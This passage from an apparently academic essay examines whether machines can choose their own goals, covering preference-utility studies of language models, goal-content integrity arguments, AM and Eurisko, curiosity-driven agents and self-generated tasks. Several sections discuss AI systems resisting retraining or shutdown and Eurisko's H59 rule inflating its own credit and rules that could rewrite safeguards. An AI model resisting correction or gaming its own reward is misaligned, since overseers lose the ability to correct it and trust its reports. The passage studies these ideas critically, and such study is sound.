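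Under this definition, what something can do depends mainly on its position in the world. McCarthy points out that East Germany denied its citizens choices, but did not deny them the kind of freedom some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

A typical chess program scores the available moves one by one and plays the best. McCarthy says that it has "a little free will" because it considers alternatives, whereas List says that it has none. They disagree less than it seems, since McCarthy thinks free will comes in degrees. The program doesn't know that it has a choice, and McCarthy thinks useful robots will need to know that they do. A robot with more free will would also consider its options as a whole. It might notice that it had too few and arrange to have more next time, like someone who learns to program to have a wider choice of jobs.

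McCarthy's robot still ranks outcomes from worse to better by a standard that his formulas presuppose. It can reason about what it could do, but the formulas give it no way to question whether its goals are the right ones.

### Endorsing one's desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other creatures with desires because they care which of their desires they act on. In 1971 he compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One hates his craving and wants it to lose its power over him, while the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt held that the unwilling addict is moved by a desire that is, in an important sense, not his own. He used the term "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

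The woman whose parents pushed her into medicine would pass Frankfurt's test if she thought about her wish to be a doctor and wanted to keep it. Passing is harder to define for a machine. A language model can easily write that it endorses its goals, because its training text is full of people saying such things. It would be better evidence if the model's judgment about an inclination changed what it did.

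Suppose an agent that keeps notes between tasks learns from its records that it tends to recommend the more expensive of two equally good products. It decides this is a bad habit, notes it, and stops, even in later tasks where nobody mentions the subject. That would be fairly good evidence of the kind of control Frankfurt had in mind. If it wrote about the habit but carried on as before, it would be more like his unwilling addict.

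The residents of Smallville partly met this requirement. They regularly used the language model to draw general conclusions about their own values and relationships. They stored these conclusions in their memories, where they influenced later plans. A language model without such a memory can reflect only within a single conversation.

Critics of Frankfurt ask why a desire about desires should have any special authority, since that desire could also come from upbringing or, in a machine, from training. If this objection succeeds, Frankfurt's test doesn't show that humans or machines have goals of their own.

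### Fitting numbers to choices

A model can't endorse its preferences unless it has some. To find out whether models have consistent ones, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would predict each model's choices. Their formula for the probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

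P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, and σ² measures how much its utility varies from one occasion to the next. Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Suppose a model chooses a new library for a town over a pet parrot 69% of the time, and a cure for malaria over the library 84% of the time. Suppose also that every σ² is ½, so that the square root is 1. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1) is 0.84, we can give the parrot a utility of 0, the library 0.5 and the cure 1.5. These utilities predict that the model will choose the cure over the parrot 93% of the time, because Φ(1.5) is 0.93. If it does, a single scale describes all its choices. If it usually chooses the parrot over the cure, its preferences are circular, and no set of utilities can fit them.

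Three outcomes are a weak test, especially as the real method also adjusts each σ. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs, and checked the utilities against choices they hadn't used to calculate them. The fit was better for more capable models. If a coin toss settled every pair, preferences would form a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was under 1%.

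The utilities also predicted other choices, though far from perfectly. A 50% chance of the parrot and a 50% chance of the cure should have a utility of 0.75, halfway between their separate utilities, and larger models came closer to this pattern. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

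A consistent ranking isn't necessarily a set of goals. Nearly everyone would put a cure for malaria above a parrot, so a model could get much of the ranking right just by knowing what people prefer. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason.

Some of the preferences are harder to explain this way. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, yet the researchers say that, when asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's. If the denial is sincere, this preference fails Frankfurt's test.

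The researchers also asked models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rate these futures lower, especially when the preference was strong. Such a preference about preferences is closer to what Frankfurt had in mind. But someone can want to keep a preference without having examined it, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

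### The useless key

Choosing between descriptions of outcomes is different from pursuing a goal over many steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in grids with walls. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time.

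The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but it may have found those grids harder, so the mistakes don't show that it cared less about the goal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to an accidental feature of the layout. The researchers also found evidence of the kind Fodor would want. The model's internal activity contained a rough map, including its own position and the goal's, and its moves broadly fitted this map.

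In one version, the model needed a key to open a door blocking its way, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. The effect was small because only about 3% of its moves were mistakes. In another version, there were two equally good routes, one with a useless key. The model collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71% against 76%).

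The model's instructions explained what keys and doors were, so it may have assumed that the key was there for a reason and picked it up just in case, as a person might. Or it may have learned from its training that keys are usually worth having. Either way, nobody had told it to collect useless keys, so people's instructions don't fully explain what it pursued. But this is poor evidence that it decided on a goal of its own, because the behavior looks more like a habit that interfered with the goal it had.

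### Changing the wording and playing a character

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection to attributing goals to language models may be that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. If somebody wants to get to Paris, we expect them to keep trying however we phrase our questions.

To reduce this problem, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders. A model that always chose the first option would then pick each option 50% of the time, so its habit would look like indifference and not a preference. This doesn't test whether a ranking would stay the same after a bigger change, such as a prompt that gives the model a different personality.

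The same evidence can support either side. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. ChatGPT-3 made more generous proposals after it had played the other role. Goldstein and Levinstein see this as a sign that models can take account of other agents. The result could also be another case of earlier text in a conversation changing what a model does.

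They suggest two replies to the objection. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so a model playing chess with you wants to beat you and has no interest in the poem it wrote for you yesterday. This fits the evidence quite well, but it means the goals last no longer than the conversation. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. That is possible, but almost any answer might please somebody, so this reply explains very little unless we can say what behaviour would count against it.

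A related objection is that the model is only playing a character, an idea that the computer scientist Murray Shanahan has developed. Suppose a chatbot plays twenty questions and says that it has thought of an object. If we regenerate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. It then never had a particular object in mind, and was only playing someone who did. Perhaps it is also only playing someone who wants to help us. The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured might then belong to the helpful assistant that models learn to play by default.

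When a language model plays a programmer and has tools that carry out its commands, it changes real files, and there may be no other goal that explains its behaviour better than the programmer's. By contrast, an actor who plays Macbeth goes home after the show, and his other goals, such as earning a living, explain his performance better than a desire to be king of Scotland. If a goal is real because of what it does in a system, then the programmer's goal is real for as long as the model plays that part. It is much less clear that the goal belongs to the model itself, since a different prompt could have the same network play a character who wants the opposite.

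## Whether a rational machine could change its final goal

A person can give a language model a new goal by writing a new prompt. Whether a machine could decide to replace its own final goal is a harder question. Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who write about the long-term risks of AI, have argued that a rational machine would nearly always refuse to do this. If they are right, the more rational a machine is, the less likely it is to achieve full autonomy, the capacity to decide one's own final goals.

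### Why an agent would keep its goal

Suppose an agent values only paperclips. It can leave its goal alone, or it can rewrite itself to value only stamps. It expects these results:

| Choice | Paperclips | Stamps | Score by the paperclip goal | Score by the stamp goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Adopt the stamp goal | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The agent still has the paperclip goal when it decides, so it compares 100 paperclips with 10 and keeps that goal. If it switched goals, it would count its 100 stamps as a success, but it doesn't value stamps now. Greater intelligence wouldn't change the decision, since it would only make the forecasts more accurate.

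*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals. A sensible agent still changes its subgoals whenever it learns something useful. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, perhaps at an arsonist's suggestion, and would then work against what it used to want. Omohundro therefore expects machines that can rewrite their own code to study themselves very carefully first.

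The argument assumes that the agent judges the whole future by its present goal. An agent could instead score each day by whatever goal it has on that day. If it makes the 10 paperclips before the switch and the 100 stamps afterwards, switching scores 110 and keeping the goal scores only 100, so it switches. It would score even higher by adopting a very easy goal. In a paper cited by a commenter on the forum LessWrong, Tom Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents resist a change of goal if they judge the future by the goal they have now. People usually judge the future this way when they care about something. For example, someone who wants a forest to survive doesn't first ask whether they will still care about it in thirty years.

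### The exceptions

Omohundro and Bostrom both accept that an agent would sometimes change its final goal. In Bostrom's main example, possible partners can inspect an agent's goals and see that it would cheat them, so it may gain by adopting honesty as a final goal. Omohundro suggests that an agent might come to value revenge, even when revenge harms it, to deter attackers. An agent might also delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and hardly ever matters. Or it might change its goals because it has a goal about them, as when someone wants to become more compassionate. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather lose some of its goals than be destroyed.

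Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a more powerful AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to value ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser obeys because that produces more paperclips.

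So a rational agent can sometimes change its final goal. But in these cases the agent uses its old goal to choose the new one, so they are poor examples of an agent deciding for itself what is worth pursuing.

A machine could also change its goal by mistake. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that no agent can have a perfect model of the world, so an agent might change its own goal without foreseeing it. That is a good reason to doubt that a machine's goals would stay fixed, but a machine that changed its goal by accident would not have decided on the new one.

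Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more radical objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to its ends. One of their critics discusses a simplified version of their example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. By then she no longer wants to paint it, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has.

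The critic replies that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but gives up something she needs to get one. This seems right if her goal is for the wall to end up blue. Southan also accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Omohundro and Bostrom need little more than that to predict what a paperclip maximiser would do.

### When the words of a goal stop making sense

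Totschnig thinks the argument wrongly separates what an agent wants from what it believes about the world. He argues that if a machine could learn about the world in general, its discoveries might affect both what its goal means and whether the goal seems valid. Goals and beliefs seem separate in a self-driving car, since engineers could program the same car to knock over stop signs, but the car learns only about roads.

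The first question is what the goal means. If a machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it, are the objects it makes still paperclips? A designer could try to avoid this question by specifying an exact alloy, shape and size. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which may turn out to be wrong. If someone ordered you to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things, you could conclude that the order is impossible to carry out, or you could try to work out what they would have wanted had they known about oxygen.

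An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If the agent adopts a better model that lacks the things its goal refers to, it has to translate the goal before it can plan. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, it may no longer have a clear definition of an atom.

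De Blanc works through a simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the one at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's method looks for the translation that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about what the agent will see and where each move will take it. The best translation he found was roughly this:

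| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Each new square gets the average value of the old squares it matches. Only old square 4 had any value, so the agent goes to new square 5, the right-hand end, as we would expect.

But if its goal had been to stand on the third square, the same translation would give new square 4 a value of 1 and new square 3 a value of about 0.5, so the agent would go to square 4. That would be correct if the designer meant "next to the right-hand end" and wrong if the designer meant "third from the left". These were the same square in the old corridor, so the original goal doesn't determine which the designer meant.

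An ontological crisis can therefore force an agent to settle something that its goal left open. Totschnig says this is full autonomy for all practical purposes, because nobody can predict how a superhuman machine would understand its goal. That seems too generous, since a judge who applies an old law to a new invention has to interpret the law but isn't free to choose a different one. Unpredictability isn't enough for autonomy either, because Turing couldn't predict all the results of his own programs. If programmers supplied the method of translation before turning the agent on, as de Blanc would like, the agent wouldn't decide even this much for itself.

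### Asking whether a goal is worth having

Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it, and adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal whichever of these is true, and calls the argument "incontrovertible".

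The argument makes it plausible that a machine could revise its final goal. People seem to do so, and engineers might build a system whose goals depend on its beliefs about what is valuable. But the argument doesn't show that revision would be rational for an agent that values only paperclips. Like an atheist who knows which acts a religion forbids, such an agent could know that people justify their goals by appealing to values without seeing this as a reason to act differently.

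Suppose instead that the agent makes paperclips because it values being useful. It will stop when people have enough paperclips, but usefulness was its final goal all along and making paperclips was only a subgoal. To have a reason to give up usefulness, it would need some further value, and the original argument would apply to that value.

However, if rationality requires more than pursuing one's present goals effectively, Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't show that giving up a final goal is irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as most people do, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He may plan flawlessly, but Parfit thought his preference was irrational. If Parfit is right, rationality includes having goals that make sense, and it might be rational for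 a machine that cares only about paperclips to change its goal.

Bostrom doesn't take a side on Parfit's example. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and the man could be very good at both. So even if Totschnig is right that a *fully* rational machine would revise an absurd goal, Bostrom could still be right that an extremely capable one might not.

### Reflecting on a goal and wanting to change it

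In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that this narrow sense of intelligence is a problem for the usual argument that AI threatens humanity. The first premise of that argument is that machines may become superintelligent and escape our control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon say the first premise requires general intelligence, which includes the human ability to reflect on goals, while the second is true only of skill at achieving given goals.

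Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary superintelligent program that plays Go. People who worry about AI expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Such a program can think about far more than the board, so Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

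Häggström replies that the program could consider that idea, but it would need a standard to judge whether one goal is better than another, and its only standard is winning at Go. It could also discover that killing everyone would cause enormous suffering without wanting to prevent it, just as you can understand why collectors love stamps without wanting any yourself.

This is a good reply to the claim that reflection by itself would make a machine change its goal, but it doesn't prove that reflection could never do so. Häggström accepts that a superintelligent machine might abandon its goal if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them is thereby motivated to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström also admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine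 can have a stable final goal that moral discoveries wouldn't change.

Revision is much easier to explain in an agent with several final goals. The woman whose parents pushed her into medicine might decide that medicine conflicts with other things she cares about, such as her independence. She can judge one goal by the others, and even Frankfurt's test relies on desires she already has. Defenders of the original argument say that people change their goals because evolution and society left them with competing aims. That may often be true, but a machine could have competing aims too.

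### What this predicts about trained models

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) describes the drives he expects in advanced AI as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A language model has no written utility function (a formula that assigns a value to every outcome), but Omohundro intended his argument to apply to neural networks as well.

But the argument applies only if an intelligent model also has a fairly stable goal that extends into the future, recognises that something would change this goal, and uses the goal to judge the change. Such a model should try to avoid retraining that would change its goal, unless it expects resistance to set that goal back more than the retraining would. A model whose only goal is to finish its current task has no such reason to resist later changes to its goals. And if training has given a model the final goal of having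 whatever values its developers choose, then by the same argument it should accept retraining.

It may also be unclear which values a model would protect. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared the values four models showed when answering multiple-choice questions with those they showed when carrying out corresponding tasks as agents. The same model often had very different priorities in the two settings. If a model's values depend this much on the setting, it may not have a single final goal to preserve.

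Even so, some experiments suggest that models can favour keeping their current values. They might have learned this from people's writing about standing by their principles, rather than through the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

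## Programs built to generate their own goals

Since the 1970s, engineers have built programs that choose or invent their own tasks, first with written rules about what is interesting and later with rewards for learning. Each program uses a standing measure of what is worth doing to decide what to try next, so it can choose new tasks without replacing its final goal.

### AM's list of things to do

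Douglas Lenat's program AM explored elementary mathematics without a theorem to prove or a problem to solve. Lenat was looking for a science "whose activities had no specific goal" (*AM*, 1976). AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, but no concept of number. Each concept had slots for information such as its definition, examples and worth, and most slots were empty. A typical task was to fill in or check one slot.

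AM kept its possible tasks on a list called the agenda. It carried out the task with the highest priority, added any new tasks that its 250 or so rules of thumb suggested along the way, and then chose again. Every task came with reasons, and the rule that suggested the task gave each reason a rating *R* of up to 1,000. If *A*, *F* and *C* are the worths of the action, the slot and the concept, then

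priority = (√(sum of *R*²) / 1,000) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*),

where the first factor can't go above 1. Suppose the task is to check examples of prime numbers, for four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The squares add up to 420,000, so the first factor is 0.648. If checking has a worth of 100, examples 700 and primes 800, the second factor is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The priority is therefore about 408, which would allow AM roughly 41 seconds of computing time for the task.

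AM reached the concept of number by loosening equality. It tested random pairs of structures and found that they were rarely equal. One of its rules was that when a condition is rarely true, a looser version may be more interesting, and this led AM to the idea of two structures having the same length.

Later AM worked out the divisors of various numbers, and another rule led it to look at extreme cases. It defined the sets of numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. It found nothing in the first set and only the number 1 in the second, so it lowered the worth of both. It found many numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes, and raised that set's worth. It then found that a number has two divisors exactly when its square has three. For example, 3 has the divisors 1 and 3, and 9 has 1, 3 and 9.

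Nobody had given AM the concept of primes or told it to study them. Lenat estimated that in a good run it produced 25 excellent new concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 bad ones. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, though it couldn't prove anything. Lenat says AM had no help in this run, but his own record shows that it prompted the user for better ways to calculate square roots and divisors.

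Lenat had set the initial worths by hand, so he tested how much they mattered by changing them all to 200. AM made much the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. Many of the worths ended up close to their values in the original run. AM's focus on primes therefore didn't depend on the initial worths, though it did depend on Lenat's rules, since he had written every formula for rating a reason and AM couldn't write new ones.

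### Rules that change rules

AM's successor, Eurisko, stored its rules in the same form as its other concepts, so that rules could change other rules. Lenat gives an example in *EURISKO*. One rule marked operations with many successes as worth generalising. It applied to H12, a rule that began with a quick check that several conditions all held. Eurisko made a version of H12 that required only one of them. The new version passed the quick check much more often but was never useful more often, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, and kept those that worked.

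Eurisko became famous for winning a war game called Traveller. Players design a fleet of spaceships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, and a single ship involves some fifty factors (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). Most players at the 1981 national tournament in California brought about 20 huge ships. Eurisko had tested its designs in a long series of simulated battles and settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In one of these battles a lifeboat had survived round after round, so Eurisko also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 it won again with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armour.

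These designs surprised everyone, but they served a goal that Lenat had chosen. He had selected games as the topic and typed in the game. Each morning he reviewed the results, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%.

In another respect, Eurisko was more independent than most programs, because its users could make requests but couldn't give it orders. A request went on the agenda with a very high priority, but a task with an even higher priority could still come first.

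Eurisko's freedom to change itself also caused trouble. One new rule, H59, quickly reached a worth of almost 999, the maximum. Lenat eventually found that whenever any rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could alter all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat had to move a small part of the code to where they couldn't change it. Another new rule called for deleting every rule the program had written, on the grounds that they were all terrible, but that rule was itself one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

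H59 suggests that a program can rewrite its own measure of worth without being fully autonomous. H59 changed what scored well without evaluating what was worth doing, and this made the program worse.

### Why AM ran dry

AM's work deteriorated after a few hundred tasks. Lenat first thought this was because AM couldn't invent new rules for the new subjects it had reached, so he built Eurisko. He changed his mind after struggling to get Eurisko to write good rules.

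Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, emphasize how a program represents its concepts. AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering or combining these pieces. Its definition of a set of sets, for instance, checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small changes like this often made sense because Lisp is so close to mathematics. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and most changes to them produced nonsense.

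Eurisko's rules had the same problem, since many were more than a page long. After Lenat divided them into pieces of about three lines each, changing them began to produce useful rules again. If this explanation is right, some of AM's apparent good taste in mathematics came from the language it was written in.

Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, found a more specific fault. His *Discovery Systems* (1987) argues that a program can keep making discoveries only if its methods also work on the concepts they produce. AM's rule for creating numbers did not meet this condition. It turned every list into a row of identical marks, so that any list of three things became T, T, T, but it could do nothing with those rows. AM used the rule only once, and Lenat, not AM, named the rows "Numbers".

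Ritchie and Hanna (1984; reprinted in a book co-edited by Partridge, 1990) doubted whether anyone could tell why AM had worked. They complained that its techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and warned that a program's success may seem to support a written theory that the program doesn't follow. Lenat's thesis partly supports this concern. In it, he lists the rules one by one, but admits that many were combined in large blocks of code, so he couldn't easily measure what each contributed.

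By 1987 Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had offered a third explanation, that such programs need an enormous stock of common knowledge. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, pointed out that nobody had properly tested any of the three. He suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts produced many interesting ones, and that a program that tried every combination would find them too, though more slowly. A student, Weimin Shen, had already written such a program, and it rediscovered multiplication, square roots and logarithms.

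This would make AM's measure of interest less important, but not useless. When Lenat made AM choose at random among all the tasks its rules had suggested, with all the worths starting equal, it took at least a hundred times as long. The measure may not have been what made it possible for AM to find good concepts, but it let AM find them in an hour.

### Curiosity as a reward

AM's rules were about mathematical things like sets and operations. A robot exploring an unfamiliar room needs a more general measure of interest, and one that has been popular since the early 1990s is surprise. The robot predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the error in its prediction:

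reward = (what it predicted − what it observed)².

Suppose a robot predicts that a push will roll a ball 10 centimetres, and the ball rolls 40. Its reward is the square of the error, 30² = 900. After some practice it predicts 38 centimetres, and the reward falls to 2² = 4, so it can get a larger reward by trying something else. This is a form of intrinsic motivation, because the reward comes from what the robot learns and not from any outside result.

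In 2018 Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, mostly video games, using only a curiosity reward. The agents often played quite well without being rewarded for their scores. Losing a life usually sends a player back to the start of the game, which the agent can already predict, so the curiosity reward alone encouraged it to stay alive.

But prediction error never fades if something is random. An agent rewarded for prediction error may watch television static forever because it can't predict what will appear next. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent switch it to a random channel. This greatly slowed the agent's progress through the maze.

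### Progress instead of surprise

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed fixing this by rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of error. Static stays unpredictable however long a program watches it, so watching it brings no reward. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues tried a reward of this kind on a robot dog on a baby's play mat. The robot tended to move on to a harder activity when its predictions about an easier one stopped improving.

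The same idea works for choosing goals. An agent can record how often it achieves each goal and define its learning progress as the size of the change in that success rate. Here is how it might choose among three goals:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a switch | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 7% |
| Lift a block that is bolted down | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 7% |
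| Stack two blocks | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 87% |

The last column assumes that the agent picks a goal at random 20% of the time and otherwise chooses in proportion to learning progress. The random choices let it find out whether a once-impossible goal has become learnable. Once it can stack blocks reliably, its progress on that goal falls to zero and it mostly chooses other goals.

A drop in success also counts as a change, so if the agent's success with the switch fell from 95% to 70%, that goal would score 25 points and the agent would practise it again. Cédric Colas and colleagues used this method in 2019 to train a simulated robot arm, which recovered skills it was losing and spent little time on blocks it couldn't reach.

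Learning progress doesn't completely solve the television problem, because the agent has to estimate its success rates from a limited number of attempts. If a goal depends on a coin toss, the agent might succeed in 8 of its first 20 attempts and 12 of the next 20. That looks like 20 percentage points of progress, though the agent has learned nothing. Basing each estimate on more attempts makes such mistakes rarer, but it also makes the agent slower to notice real progress.

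### An agent that practises its own goals

Researchers call an agent autotelic if it generates, selects and practises its own goals. Suppose one has a robot arm and a table with a block on it. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks a goal, such as getting the block to a point 30 centimetres from the left edge, and favours the kinds of goal on which it is making progress.
2. It acts. Its network takes both the current situation and the goal as inputs, so one network can learn to pursue many goals.
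3. It scores itself with a built-in test, for example whether the block is within 5 centimetres of the target.
4. It adjusts its network and updates its record of learning progress.

If an agent misses its target and moves a block to 45 centimetres instead, the failed attempt is still a good example of how to move a block to 45 centimetres. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues showed in 2017 that an agent learns much faster if it also stores its failures as successes at reaching goals it didn't have at the time.

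The agent in this example picks each target without help, but it can only pick positions for the block. It couldn't decide to build a tower and knock it over, because its designers gave it no way to represent that goal or to tell whether it had succeeded. Some later agents partly overcome this limit by using language. In one, also by Colas and colleagues, a simulated companion describes what the agent has done, and the agent recombines the words into goals that nobody has mentioned.

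### Language models that invent tasks

Learning progress can't distinguish an interesting task from a dull one. An agent could make progress for years by stacking blocks of slightly different sizes. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues therefore asked a language model which learnable tasks people would find interesting, on the theory that human writing contains a lot of information about that.

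Their next system, OMNI-EPIC (2024), had language models invent the tasks as well. A model reads about earlier tasks that a simulated robot has mastered or failed, and describes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving sections. It then writes the code for the simulated world and for a test of success. The system also prompts a model to compare the task with similar ones and reject it if it isn't interestingly different. The robot trains on the tasks that pass, and the results go into the archive used to generate later tasks. OMNI-EPIC thus relies on what a model has learned from text to judge what is interesting, whereas Lenat had to write down the criteria himself.

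Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, uses one language model to write and solve programming puzzles. The model might write a program that doubles every number in a list and reverses the order, then predict what the program does to 1, 2, 3. The computer runs the program and checks the prediction, which should be 6, 4, 2. In other puzzles, the model has to work out a possible input or the program itself. Although the model had already learned from human text, this stage of its training used no problems written by people. The model got better at mathematics as well as programming.

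The reward for setting a puzzle is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the proportion of attempts that solve it, but a puzzle that no attempt solves earns 0. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved every time earns 0. Unlike learning progress, this rewards puzzles for being hard now, whether or not the model is improving at them. A puzzle about predicting a coin toss would earn 0.5 forever, which is the television problem again. Absolute Zero avoids this by running each program more than once and rejecting any that gives different results.

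A reliable checker is harder to find outside programming. In R-Zero, another system from 2025, one copy of a model sets mathematics questions for another, and the most common answer counts as correct. As the questions got harder, that answer was wrong more often. An agent that sets its own goals and also judges its own success can end up rewarding agreement with itself, which is similar to what H59 did.

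Most agents in everyday use have no such mechanism. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues observe in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that agents can now plan, use tools and divide up a task, but still depend on outside instructions.

### Whose interest is it?

People supplied the measure of interestingness in all these systems. Lenat wrote AM's formulas, other researchers defined learning progress, and OMNI-EPIC uses a model trained on human writing to judge what people would find interesting. A sceptic can therefore correctly say that the machine doesn't choose its final goal, only how to pursue the one its designers gave it. AM could come to rate numbers with one divisor as uninteresting, but it couldn't evaluate whether interestingness, as Lenat had defined it, was worth pursuing.

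The particular goals may still be the machine's own, even if they have an outside origin. If an outside origin ruled that out, goals that come from human curiosity wouldn't be our own either, since nobody chooses to be curious. In 2012 Celeste Kidd and colleagues found that babies of seven and eight months look away sooner from events that are either very predictable or very surprising. In a 2021 experiment by Alexandr Ten and colleagues, adults could choose freely among several learning games, one of which was impossible to learn. Their choices depended partly on how quickly they were improving, so human curiosity seems to be driven partly by something like learning progress.

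One difference is that people can also judge their curiosity by other standards. A student fascinated by chess may decide that it is ruining her degree and stop, even though she is still improving. An agent rewarded only for learning progress has no reason to stop while it is still making progress.

People also stay interested in a subject after their learning slows. A biologist may take up ants because they are puzzling and still care about them forty years later, whereas an agent that follows learning progress drops a goal as soon as its success rate levels off. AM was a little more like the biologist, because it stored a worth for each concept and could return to one that had proved fruitful. When Lenat fixed every worth at 200, AM worked in short bursts and then switched to something unrelated. The stored worths had given it something like lasting interests, although it did not set the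 criteria for what made a concept interesting.

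## What AI agents choose when the choice is left to them

Unlike AM and Eurisko, an ordinary language model with tools has no explicit measure of what is interesting. Since 2025, several research groups have given such agents time but no task, to see what they would do.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put coding assistants in control of a body on a small simulated island. The island has platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, and twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent reads a text description of where everything is, and can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects. There is no score. In the main experiment, thirteen agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours there. Every hour, the researchers' software cleared the conversation and returned the objects to their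 starting positions. Only the agent's own files carried over: a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any notes or programs it had written.

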